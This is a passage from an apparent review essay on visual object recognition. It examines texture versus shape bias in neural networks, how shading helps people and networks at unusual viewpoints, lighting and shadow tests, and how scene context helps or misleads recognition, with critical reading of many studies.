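Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The pattern also depends on the kind of image, since networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced.

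In an image 224 pixels wide, the shuffled squares are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. The basic ResNet-50 still works with the larger squares but mostly fails with the smaller ones, so it seems to depend mainly on parts of intermediate size, perhaps a head or a wheel, rather than on fine texture or the whole outline. But shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, and the 6 × 6 grid has more of these edges, which may cause part of the drop in accuracy.

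A defender of texture bias can reply that the shuffle was simply a stronger intervention than the filter. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the two. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated how far apart the categories were, relative to the spread within each category:

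$$J = \frac{S_{\text{between}}}{S_{\text{within}}}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The semantic degradation index (SDI) is zero if an alteration leaves the image categories as separable as before. Jiang and colleagues compared alterations with similar SDI values and found that all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blurring, which reduces texture, than after a smooth distortion that bends shapes. They conclude that these networks do rely more on texture than on shape.

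This isn't conclusive, because blurring also weakens edges. One of Jiang and colleagues' two measures of preserved shape fell to 0.57 of its original value under blur. A smooth distortion probably leaves most parts of an object recognisable, so a network that depends on medium-sized parts could produce both Jiang and colleagues' result and Burgert and colleagues' result. SDI also measures information in hand-designed features, which may not be the information a network uses.

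### Is convolution to blame?

In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from convolution itself. Convolution works with small neighbourhoods, and pooling, which summarises the responses within a region, discards the exact positions that define a shape. In Kayyam's view, more data won't fix this. According to the abstract, published under the formal title *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, apparent evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments. On this reading, Burgert and colleagues' results don't contradict texture bias, because a network can recognise a wheel without recognising how a car's wheels, windows and roof fit together.

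Kayyam trained small networks on 5,000 images of striped squares and dotted circles, in which either shape or texture was enough to classify every image correctly. The texture covered only the object, which avoids the background problem. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified the images by texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests both showed that they relied more on texture.

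The experiment is less convincing about the cause. A fully connected network, which has no small neighbourhoods built in, and a vision transformer also did better with texture alone, so convolution can't explain the preference they share. In an image 28 pixels wide, stripes and dots may simply be easier to detect than the difference between a square and a circle. Hermann and colleagues had made a more even comparison, using large letters made of many copies of a small letter so that shape and texture differed only in scale. Their convolutional networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

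### Testing shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues doubt that style transfer separates shape from texture at all. If the "content" of a cue-conflict image were its shape, networks' success in naming it should be related to their success with silhouettes and line drawings. They found this relationship mainly for line drawings, so the content seems to be more local edges than whole outline. Networks' success with the textures was also related to their success with pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

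Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. For each cue, the score is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct category in the model's ranking of all its categories. A first place adds 1 and a tenth place adds 0.1. Reporting the two sensitivities separately avoids the problem with the ratio. For example, training a network to resist tiny adversarial changes raises its shape bias on cue-conflict images, but on REFINED-BIAS it doesn't raise sensitivity to either cue.

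An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict ones. This is good evidence that the network can use shape, but weaker evidence about which cue it favours when the two disagree, because the new images contain no conflict. Burgert and colleagues' test has no conflict either, so both results are compatible with a texture bias when the cues disagree. Kim and colleagues also selected categories that models could recognise from one cue, whereas the objects in most photographs offer both.

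### The same pieces in a different arrangement

Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to separate local from global shape. An image generator produces a picture of an animal, such as a wolf, from 16 square pieces that form a different animal, such as an elephant, when rearranged. A model that uses only the contents of the pieces should give the same answer to both pictures, so it can't get both right. The score is the share of 72 such pairs in which the model names both animals correctly from nine options. Guessing would score $1/81$, or about 1.2%.

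| Model | How it was trained | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Matching images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (G/14) | Matching images with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 (B/14) | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| BagNet (33-pixel patches) | Labelled images | 5.5% |

The best models approached human performance. SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on labels have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (about 75% and 76%), so an ordinary test doesn't show the difference between them. The BagNet's low score makes it unlikely that models succeed by using the edges where neighbouring pieces meet.

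Doshi and colleagues also restricted which small patches of an image DINOv2's middle layers could combine. The score dropped sharply when these layers could combine each patch only with patches up to two steps away, but hardly changed when they could combine it only with more distant ones. DINOv2 therefore needs information from widely separated parts of the image, as recognising an overall arrangement requires.

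This result supports part of Kayyam's case, since the ordinary convolutional network did badly. But the vision transformer trained on labels did little better, which again suggests that training matters at least as much as convolution. The successful models differed from the others in both training method and amount of training data, and Doshi and colleagues did not vary these separately. The test also had only 72 pairs, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

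Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. The two measures correlated at 0.64 across the 86 models. A network can thus classify cue-conflict images by shape without being good at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

### Shape bias under changed conditions

Geirhos and colleagues found that their shape-biased ResNet-50 performed better than the ordinary one under almost every distortion they tried, such as noise and changes in contrast, but not under blur. Many researchers took this to mean that more shape bias makes a network more robust.

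Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* by training two ResNet-50s on the same 128 categories. They replaced about half of one network's training images with versions that kept mainly the contours, and about half of the other's with versions whose patches were shuffled, which kept mainly the texture. They tested both on 15 kinds of corrupted image. The shape-biased network had a higher average accuracy (45.6% against 41.3%) and was clearly better with noise and fog. The texture-biased network was better with elastic distortion (60.5% against 56.6%) and with all four kinds of blur, where its advantage ranged from only 0.3 points for defocus blur to 6.6 for zoom blur. Qiu and colleagues explain that these corruptions alter shape more than texture, which makes texture the more reliable cue.

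They also found that the better cue depends on the object. Networks trained on contours were more accurate than networks trained on shuffled patches for manufactured objects (72% against 64%), but less accurate for animals (68% against 75%). Vehicles are manufactured objects, so learning the outline of a school bus from ordinary views should help a network recognize it.

None of the 15 corruptions shows the object from another side, but a change of viewpoint resembles elastic distortion in one respect, because it also alters the outline. An outline is the two-dimensional projection of a solid object. Treat the bus as a box 12 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high, seen by a distant, level camera. If the bus has turned by an angle $\theta$ from facing the camera, its outline has a width of

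$$12\sin\theta + 2.5\cos\theta$$

metres and a height of 3 metres. The outline is therefore slightly taller than it is wide from the front, 2.7 times as wide as it is tall after a turn of 30 degrees, and four times as wide from the side. From directly above, it is a rectangle of 12 by 2.5 metres, which would fit a lorry trailer just as well. A network that trusts the outline could then choose "trailer" with confidence, while one that relies on yellow paint might still be right.

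Earlier results also give little reason to expect shape bias to prevent these failures. AlexNet had the highest shape bias of Geirhos and colleagues' four networks, yet it misclassified almost all of Alcorn and colleagues' randomly posed objects. It is also a weaker classifier in general, which may explain some of those errors. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, training on rotated photographs left shape bias unchanged, so the measure doesn't show whether a network has been trained on sideways objects. Even the ability to recognise arrangements may help only modestly. DINOv2 was far ahead of ResNet-50 on the anagrams but led by only nine percentage points in Nam and colleagues' shape-matching test.

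Relying on texture can also fail from some viewpoints. A surface tilted 60 degrees away from the camera appears at half its width, which squeezes the pattern on it, and a view from underneath hides the painted panels. The outline is also only part of an object's shape. Shading and the edges inside the outline can still distinguish a bus from a trailer if the network has learned to use them.

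## Shading and outline from unfamiliar viewpoints

When an object turns, its outline can change completely, but shading and the edges inside the outline still carry information about its solid shape. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and networks use this information, and whether it helps more from unusual viewpoints. Their term "3D cues" means shading and attached shadows, which are shadows that one part of an object casts on another.

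### Shaded and flat versions of the same view

Cutler and colleagues took 100 computer models from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D shapes. The models belong to ten categories, five of them animals (fish, elephants, butterflies, birds and bears) and five manufactured objects (helmets, mailboxes, bathtubs, mugs and phones). The researchers rendered each model in white on a black background from 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, and covered each of these 1,200 views with 100 textures, ten from each category. They made every combination in two versions,

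$$I_{\text{shaded}}(x) = g(x)\,T(x), \qquad I_{\text{flat}}(x) = m(x)\,T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the texture's colour at pixel $x$, $g(x)$ is the brightness of the white model, and $m(x)$ is 1 on the object and 0 on the background. The flat version is a textured silhouette. The shaded version also shows the object's relief, including inner edges such as the border of an elephant's ear against its body. This gave 120,000 images of each kind.

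The researchers labelled a view canonical if the object faced the camera or appeared in profile, and noncanonical if it faced away. About a third of the views were noncanonical. The camera only moved around each object, so no image shows an object upside down or from underneath. The noncanonical views, such as a bear seen from behind, are therefore much less unusual than a view of an overturned bus.

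### Shape bias with shading added

The five networks were Swin, a vision transformer called ViT-16, and three versions of ResNet-50. One version was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, one on ordinary and stylised photographs, and one on photographs with varying amounts of blur. All five classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so Cutler and colleagues added up the probabilities of the categories for each object, such as seven kinds of bear, and took the object with the highest total as the network's answer.

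With flat images, the networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27% of the time, for an average shape bias of 56%. With shading, they named the shape about 46% of the time and the texture 19%, and shape bias rose to 70%. Only about half of this rise comes from better shape recognition, since shape bias would have been about 63% if the networks had still named the texture 27% of the time. Shading darkens parts of the texture, which may have made it harder for the networks to recognise. People, however, named textures slightly more accurately in the shaded images.

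Even the flat images gave higher shape biases than the original cue-conflict test. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 56%, compared with 22% on Geirhos and colleagues' images. One likely reason is that the texture no longer covers the background, a change that also raised shape bias in Doshi and colleagues' experiment. Special training made little difference on the flat images. The ResNet-50 trained partly on stylised photographs scored 58%, and the one trained on blurred photographs scored 59%.

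People were much better at naming the shapes. In a first experiment, 125 students were right 87% of the time with flat images and 92% with shaded ones. Each student saw the same 80 combinations in both versions, in random order, so recognising the shaded version first may sometimes have helped them name the flat one. The benefit of shading could therefore be somewhat larger than five percentage points.

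### Who gains from shading, and in which views

A second experiment separated the two kinds of view. The students again named the shape, with no time limit. Shading made no significant difference in usual views, where they were right 95% of the time with or without it. In unusual views, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%.

The networks showed the opposite pattern. Shading raised their average accuracy by 12 percentage points in usual views and 8 in unusual ones, and all five networks gained more in usual views.

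Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure. This helps most when the outline alone is not distinctive enough, as in many views from behind. They think that networks instead treat shading as a surface pattern, like fur or coloured feathers, and match patterns of light and dark to those in their training images. Shading would then help networks most in usual views, because the training photographs contain more of them.

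The human result is weaker support for this than it looks, because accuracy in usual views was already close to its maximum. The students had to remember which of ten keys stood for which object, so some of the 5% they got wrong were probably slips that no visual cue could have prevented. Showing the images only briefly, as Ollikka and colleagues did, would lower accuracy and leave room for shading to improve it.

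The networks had plenty of room to improve, but how the 12-point and 8-point gains compare depends on the accuracy each started from. Suppose the networks were right about 45% of flat usual views and 15% of flat unusual ones, which are invented figures consistent with the overall 35%. The gains would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.62 for usual views and 1.69 for unusual ones, so on this scale shading would help slightly more in unusual views. If the starting points were 40% and 25%, the factors would be 1.63 and 1.48, and shading would help more in usual views, as it does in percentage points.

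The two sets of views also differ in how informative their outlines are. When the camera is level and distant, an object's outline from behind is the mirror image of its outline from the front, so a flat bear should be about as hard to recognise from behind as from the front. But the usual views also include profiles, which tend to have the most distinctive outlines. People may need shading in unusual views mainly because none of those views is a profile, rather than because they rarely see the backs of things.

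These results may not hold for models released in 2025 or 2026. Three of the five networks tested share a single design, the newest design dates from about 2021, and none is a vision-language model.

### Retraining a network to ignore texture

The students knew to name the shape, but the networks had no such instruction, so a network could recognise the shape and still answer with the texture. Cutler and colleagues point out that this difference can't explain why people did better overall. Even if every texture answer counted as correct, the networks would have been right only about 62% of the time on flat images, against 87% for people. But it could still explain why shading helped people and networks in different views.

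The researchers then fine-tuned ViT-16 to name the ten shapes. Every shape appeared with every texture, so texture could not help identify the shape. They trained only on shaded images, using either all the views or only the usual ones. For each set of views, they trained one version by updating all the network's weights and another by updating only the final layer, which combines existing features into an answer.

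| Viewer | Usual, flat | Usual, shaded | Unusual, flat | Unusual, shaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| Final layer, all views | 84.4% | 97.7% | 83.2% | 97.7% |
| Final layer, usual views | 85.6% | 97.8% | 77.9% | 92.4% |
| All weights, usual views | over 97% | over 97% | 97.2% | 99.3% |

Before fine-tuning, ViT-16 named 62% of the shaded shapes correctly. Retraining only the final layer raised this above 90%, so the network's existing features contained most of the information it needed. Cutler and colleagues' statement that accuracy on shaded images rose above 97% after all four kinds of training holds for the images they held back during training. But the network whose final layer was trained only on usual views named 92.4% of the shapes correctly from unusual views.

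This network's results also count against treating the pattern of gains as evidence of 3D structure. Shading raised its accuracy by 12.2 points in usual views and 14.5 in unusual ones, so, like people, it gained more in unusual views. But its features had not changed, so either they already captured some 3D structure or a system can show the human pattern without it. Part of the gain comes from training only on shaded images, which made all flat images unfamiliar. Cutler and colleagues are unsure whether this network is really more like a person, since people need no special training to show the pattern.

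They also use the fine-tuned networks to reject a simpler explanation of the human result, that shading just makes images of unusual views easier to tell apart. If so, they argue, a network with all its weights free to change should do better on shaded unusual views than on flat ones, but it did about equally well on both. This argument would be stronger if the network had not trained on the same objects. A network that has learned the outlines of 100 particular objects may no longer need shading, while a person who has never seen them still does.

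The shared objects also limit what the 97.2% and 99.3% show. The held-back images combined the same models with other textures, and the final test included the training images. The network trained on usual views had already seen the objects that it was tested on from unusual views. An average object had about four unusual views out of twelve, so most of these were probably within 60 degrees of a view in the training set. Their outlines were also roughly mirror images of outlines the network had already seen.

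The network therefore generalised to new views of familiar objects, but not to new objects. Generalising to new objects is harder, and AlexNet largely failed to do it after Alcorn and colleagues trained it on odd poses. But it isn't always so hard. Madan and colleagues trained their networks on 40 object models per category and tested them on ten new ones, with cameras and lights in every direction. ResNet-18's accuracy fell only from 75% to 70%, and the vision transformer's did not fall.

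Networks can also learn about solid shape if their task requires it. In *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes*, Fouhey, Gupta and Zisserman (2016) trained a convolutional network to predict 12 properties of sculptures, such as whether a sculpture has a hole or touches the ground at a single point. Sculptors tend to repeat themselves, so the network could have recognised the artist and inferred the shape from that. They therefore tested it on artists whose work was not in the training set. Experiments with synthetic images suggested that the network used a mixture of shading, contours and texture. An ImageNet classifier is not trained to predict shape, so it may use shading more superficially, but this would be a result of its training and not a limit on what networks can do.

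### Brightness, colour and direction of light

Cutler and colleagues varied whether shading was present but did not vary the direction of the light. Moving the light would test more directly how a network uses shading. If a classifier relies on familiar patterns of light and dark, light from below might mislead it, as it misleads people about bumps and dents.

Few tests examine this, because most studies of lighting change only the brightness. *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, 2023) tested six classifiers at 22 brightness settings. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.8% on unaltered images to 59.6% at the most extreme setting, and AlexNet's fell from 71.6% to 33.8%. In Alcorn and colleagues' test with three brightness settings, accuracy on odd poses hardly changed, but for a typical object, only 47% of the 50 most frequent labels were the same at all three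 settings. *PUG* (2023), from Meta, includes a set of rendered images in which lighting varies separately from pose, background, size and texture, so researchers can measure its effect without changing the object.

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, came closer to changing the direction of the light. They photographed five objects, including a cup and a stuffed dolphin, under ceiling lights or a white, red, green or blue spotlight 23 centimetres in front of the object. They trained ResNet-18 on some combinations of object and light and tested it on the others, always using 800 training images. When each object had appeared under only two of the five lights, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. With four of the five lights, the gap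 was still more than ten points.

Sakai and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap. One method adds a term to the loss,

$$\lambda\,\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert_2$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two images of the same category and $g$ is the activity of one of the network's layers. The term penalises the network for responding differently to the two images, for example because the light has changed. With three of the five lights in training, it raised accuracy on the new combinations by about 20 points. Simply training for much longer also helped, even after accuracy on familiar combinations had stopped improving. These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the training settings that worked best on new combinations in a separate trial, which nobody could do without examples of the new conditions.

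This experiment doesn't isolate the direction of light. None of the lights came from below, and four of the five conditions differ only in colour. A network that had learned to recognise a cup by its colour would also fail under a red lamp.

In Madan and colleagues' renderings, light came from below as often as from above. They report no clear pattern in the light conditions that caused errors, although they plot only the camera settings. When their search changed only the lights, it found a nearby error for 65% of the images that the vision transformer had classified correctly, with an average change of 4.6%. But the search could change the lights' size and colour as well as their position. Because these networks had trained with light from every direction, their results don't show how a network trained on ordinary photographs would respond to light from below.

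### Shadows that point the wrong way

Researchers can ask vision-language models about the light directly. To build ShadowBench, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026, *Where Did the Light Come From?*) used pairs of photographs of the same scene, with and without an object, to separate the object and its shadow from the background. They then made three versions of each scene. The first had the correct shadow, and the second had no shadow. In the third, they mirrored the object and its shadow together but left the background unchanged, so the shadow no longer matched the light in the rest of the scene.

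They tested 21 models on 458 scenes. In the first two tasks in the table, the possible directions were left, right and down. In the last task, the models saw the correct and mirrored versions side by side and had to choose the correct one. Three students answered the same questions for 80 scenes per task.

| | Direction of a visible shadow | Direction of a removed shadow | Correct image of two |
|---|---|---|---|
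| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 46.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.8% | 42.0% | 50.3% |
| People | 93.2% | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The best models were almost as good as people at reporting the direction of a visible shadow, but they had much more trouble using the rest of the scene to work out where a missing shadow should fall. People did well on the same images, so ambiguity can't explain the difficulty. Asking the models to reason in writing did not help, but they did better when an image generator drew the missing shadow and they then read its direction. Morita and colleagues suggest that generators learn more about light because their training requires them to reproduce it.

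These errors concern shadows on the ground and light from the left or right. A model could fail at this task and still recognise objects under any light, since naming a cup doesn't require knowing where its shadow should fall. The benchmark doesn't test light from below, and its scenes contain no shadows that point upwards in the picture.

### Estimating shape without assuming overhead light

A network can estimate shape from shading without the human assumption that light comes from above. Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024), in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, trained a small image generator to produce possible surfaces for a shaded image, working on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The training images showed 400 objects lit from random directions, and the researchers added copies of many patches with bumps and dents swapped. The training therefore did not favor overhead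 light, and for ambiguous images the network produced both bumps and dents, much as people can see both.

Han and colleagues note that their method could be extended to include a preference for overhead light. A network might also learn this preference from ordinary photographs, where light usually comes from above, but experiments on a network trained with random lighting can't show whether this happens. A classifier might not need the preference, since it may be able to name most objects without distinguishing bumps from dents.

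## Objects in scenes that break physical and contextual rules

An object's surroundings also provide cues to what it is. A mug usually stands on a surface, is smaller than the chair beside it, and appears in kitchens more often than in bathrooms. A viewer can use these cues to recognise a mug that is too small or blurred to identify from its shape. But the same cues mislead the viewer if the mug floats in the air, is as big as the chair, or stands on the edge of a bath.

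### How much weight a scene deserves

Suppose that a viewer has to choose between categories $A$ and $B$ from an object's appearance $o$ and the scene $s$. If objects of each category look the same in every scene, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid o, s)}{P(B \mid o, s)} = \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the object and the second is the evidence from the scene.

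In an invented example, cars are 200 times as common as boats in car parks. If a distant blur's appearance favours "boat" by 10 to 1, it is still probably a car, by 20 to 1. If the object is close and its hull is in full view, its appearance might favour "boat" by 100,000 to 1, which makes it a boat by 500 to 1. A viewer who takes the blur for a car will occasionally be wrong, but no better rule is available. A viewer who answers "car" when the hull is in full view gives the scene too much weight.

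Using context is rational when an object is hard to see, but it is a fault when context overrides clear evidence of the object's shape. A drop in accuracy in odd scenes doesn't by itself show which of these has happened, so researchers have to vary how visible the object is to find out.

### Ten experiments on context

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) tested how people recognize objects in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each of its ten experiments had 80 online participants. A box first marked where the object would be. The photograph then appeared, usually for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed one word to name the object.

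Showing the whole photograph instead of only the object multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, which spanned about one degree of visual angle (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). For objects eight times as wide, it multiplied accuracy by only 1.1. Accuracy also rose as more of the surroundings became visible.

Moderately blurring the surroundings made no difference, but heavy blurring removed their benefit. Blurring the object itself did more harm, at least for medium-sized objects. Cutting the photograph into four pieces and shuffling them had no effect, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces lowered accuracy. When the researchers replaced the surroundings with a texture that had similar low-level statistics, people did slightly worse than with no surroundings. The benefit therefore seems to come from recognising the scene rather than from colours and textures alone.

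People use context quickly. Seeing the surroundings for only 25 milliseconds before the object appeared helped them recognize it, and accuracy hardly changed when the photograph was shown for 50 milliseconds instead of 200. A masking pattern after 50 or 100 milliseconds reduced the benefit of context but did not affect how well people recognized objects without surroundings. This suggests that the brain needs further processing to combine an object with its scene.

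In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into other photographs. A suitable scene helped people recognise small objects, while an unsuitable scene made them less accurate than they were with no scene.

### Breaking the rules separately

A single photograph can break several rules at once. To test the rules separately, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, moved and enlarged objects from 36 categories in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments. The target was always in the centre of the picture with nothing in front of it. Participants again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then typed one word.

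| Condition | What the researchers did | Images | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Left the object in its usual place | 2,309 | Higher than with no context, mainly for small objects |
| No context | Replaced everything around it with grey or noise | 2,309 | The comparison for the other rows |
| Gravity | Raised it 25 centimetres, so that nothing supported it | 2,934 | Below normal, and for small objects slightly below no context |
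| Co-occurrence | Put it on an unlikely surface, such as a microwave in a bathroom | 1,453 | Below normal |
| Size | Made it two, three or four times as large | 5,858 | Below normal |
| Gravity and co-occurrence | Hung it by a wall, window or doorway in an unlikely room | 910 | For small objects, well below no context |

People are misled too, since they recognised a small object less well when it floated in a scene where it didn't belong than when it had no scene around it.

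The result for size is surprising because people normally recognise an object more easily when it takes up more of the picture. One explanation is that people judge an object's real size from its apparent distance, so an apple that seems as large as a chair is hard to accept as an apple. Size may also affect the gravity condition, since a raised object can look farther away and therefore larger than it is.

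Bomatter and colleagues also built a network, CRTNet, that processes the cropped object and the whole image separately. It makes one prediction $y_t$ from the object alone and another, $y_{t,c}$, from the object and the scene, then combines them:

$$y = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

Here $p$ is the network's confidence in its prediction from the object alone. The scene counts for less when the object is clear, roughly as in Bayes' rule.

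Normal surroundings raised CRTNet's accuracy by 4 percentage points for both small and large objects. For small objects, every violation lowered accuracy below its no-context level. Across the six conditions and two object sizes, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89. The correlation was 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, and 0.66 for DenseNet, a convolutional network that received only the cropped object.

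However, a version of CRTNet that answered from the cropped object alone also had a correlation of 0.89, so a network can match the human pattern without using the scene. Much of the correlation may arise because small objects are harder for both people and networks to recognise. Objects may also be harder to recognise in some conditions, for example against a bright window. If so, part of the drop in human accuracy is not caused by broken rules.

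### People and networks on the same pasted objects

The pasted photographs are better for comparing how strongly people and networks depend on context. Bomatter and colleagues report the accuracies below. Some of the human figures differ from those in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper, which gives 67.0% instead of 77.4% for the largest objects without surroundings. People could type any word while the networks chose from a fixed list, so differences within a row are more meaningful than differences between people and CRTNet.

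| Viewer and object size | Original photograph | Pasted into a suitable scene | No surroundings | Pasted into an unsuitable scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, about 1° | 56.0% | 18.8% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| People, about 2° | 66.8% | 48.6% | 38.9% | 22.3% |
| People, about 4° | 78.9% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| People, about 8° | 88.7% | 70.7% | 77.4% | 59.0% |
| CRTNet, about 1° | 50.2% | 43.9% | 17.4% | 10.6% |
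| CRTNet, about 2° | 78.4% | 81.4% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| CRTNet, about 4° | 91.5% | 87.3% | 76.6% | 51.1% |
| CRTNet, about 8° | 92.9% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 66.4% |

Compared with no surroundings, an unsuitable scene lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for people and CRTNet, 15.6 and 16.1 percentage points on average over the four object sizes. These drops include any harm from the pasting itself, such as unnatural edges. For the largest objects, even a suitable scene lowered human accuracy from 77.4% to 70.7%.

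*Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of backgrounds in ImageNet, avoids this problem by pasting objects in both conditions. It defines the background gap as accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own category minus accuracy with random backgrounds. The nearest equivalent here is the difference in accuracy between suitable and unsuitable scenes, which averages 19.5 points for people, 32.8 for CRTNet, and 3.0 for DenseNet, which received almost none of the scene.

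By this measure, CRTNet depends on context considerably more than people do, but the human gap may be small because people gained little from the suitable scenes, where they probably noticed wrong sizes and odd edges. So the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that an unsuitable scene harms a network built to use context at least as much as it harms people.

Odd scenes still lowered people's accuracy when the objects were large, which suggests that people also let a scene override fairly clear evidence, at least when they see the image for only 200 milliseconds. Neither study tested people on odd scenes without a time limit.

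### Removing and swapping ImageNet backgrounds

Ordinary classifiers learn to use context even though they have no separate component for it. Abbas and Deny's weaker networks seemed to use even the orientation of the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how much 35 models depend on context, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-editing network, and checked each background by eye for traces of the object.

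Models recognised objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds 12 to 16 percentage points less often than in the original photographs. Part of this loss may come from objects being cut out imperfectly or from the strangeness of a blank background. The reverse test, which shows only the background, doesn't have this problem. Six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

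Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects into 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairs by how different the new object's category was from the original object's. They measured this difference using the list of weights that a trained classifier has for each category, since similar categories tend to have similar weights. For each of ten classifiers, they calculated the cosine distance between the two categories' lists, then rescaled the distances and averaged them across classifiers. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most different pairs, and it fell for all 35 models.

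Stranger scenes do not always make recognition worse. When Bersch and colleagues measured difference by the meanings of the category names instead, the curves had other shapes. Against some backgrounds, objects became easier to recognise as the mismatch grew. These backgrounds were more often rooms and other human settings than natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

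### Whether larger models depend less on context

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models had to classify cars as city types, such as compacts, or country types, such as pickups. Each picture showed a car against a city or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score was its accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car type, background and object type.

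Parameter count had a correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with this score. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model did better on ImageNet 25 times. On the car test, it did better 12 times and worse 13 times, and scored 4.2 points lower on average.

The score measures more than dependence on context, because a model that labels too many cars "country" will do badly on some city cars even if it does not use the background. A breakdown of the images gives more direct evidence that larger models improved mainly where the scene helped. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the second object both suited the car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it.

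The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.5 in both cases. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection with a gain of up to 25 points, but this is harder to accept. The 25 points are the difference between the average scores of models trained on two datasets of similar size, and the models also differed in other ways. Models trained on another carefully selected dataset of about that size led by only nine points.

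Larger chat models show no clear advantage either. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 vision-language models could tell if certain objects were present in 1,000 unedited COCO photographs. Half of the 2,000 questions were about objects that were present but unexpected, and half were about absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a ball on a baseball field. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 79.6. However, GPT-5 had chosen which objects counted as unexpected, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

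*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) also found that 15 vision-language models, including the strongest, often relied on misleading associations. Training on synthetic examples made them less likely to rely on new ones but lowered their overall performance, as we would expect if such associations usually help.

### When the object is clear

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) varied how visible an object was and how well it suited its scene, to distinguish rational use of context from a fault. They replaced an object in each photograph, such as a laptop in an office, with others that were related to the scene to varying degrees. They then added noise to the object, its surroundings or both, and asked six vision-language models to name the object.

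Moderate noise over the object lowered accuracy from about 80% to 50% for the original objects, but to almost zero for replacements of a different kind. The models were evidently inferring the obscured object from its scene, which is a rational strategy but works only when the object belongs there.

When the object was clear but unrelated to the scene, accuracy rose steadily as the noise over the surroundings got stronger, so the scene had been interfering with recognition of a clearly visible object. Noise around an object also makes it stand out, and moderate noise helped with most other objects too, but only unrelated objects benefited most from the strongest noise. But most of the drop in accuracy without noise came from changing the kind of object rather than from the mismatch with the scene. Accuracy stayed at about 80% when the replacement was the same kind of object as the original,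 but was about 50% for other kinds that suited the scene and 40% for those that did not.

Li and colleagues' results by object size also suggest that models rely too much on context. GPT-5 missed unexpected objects about 10 percentage points more often than objects in an ordinary test, whether the objects were small or large. If models used context only to make up for poor visibility, the gap should appear mainly for small objects. However, the two tests asked about different objects, so the large unexpected ones may also have been harder to see, for instance because they were partly hidden.

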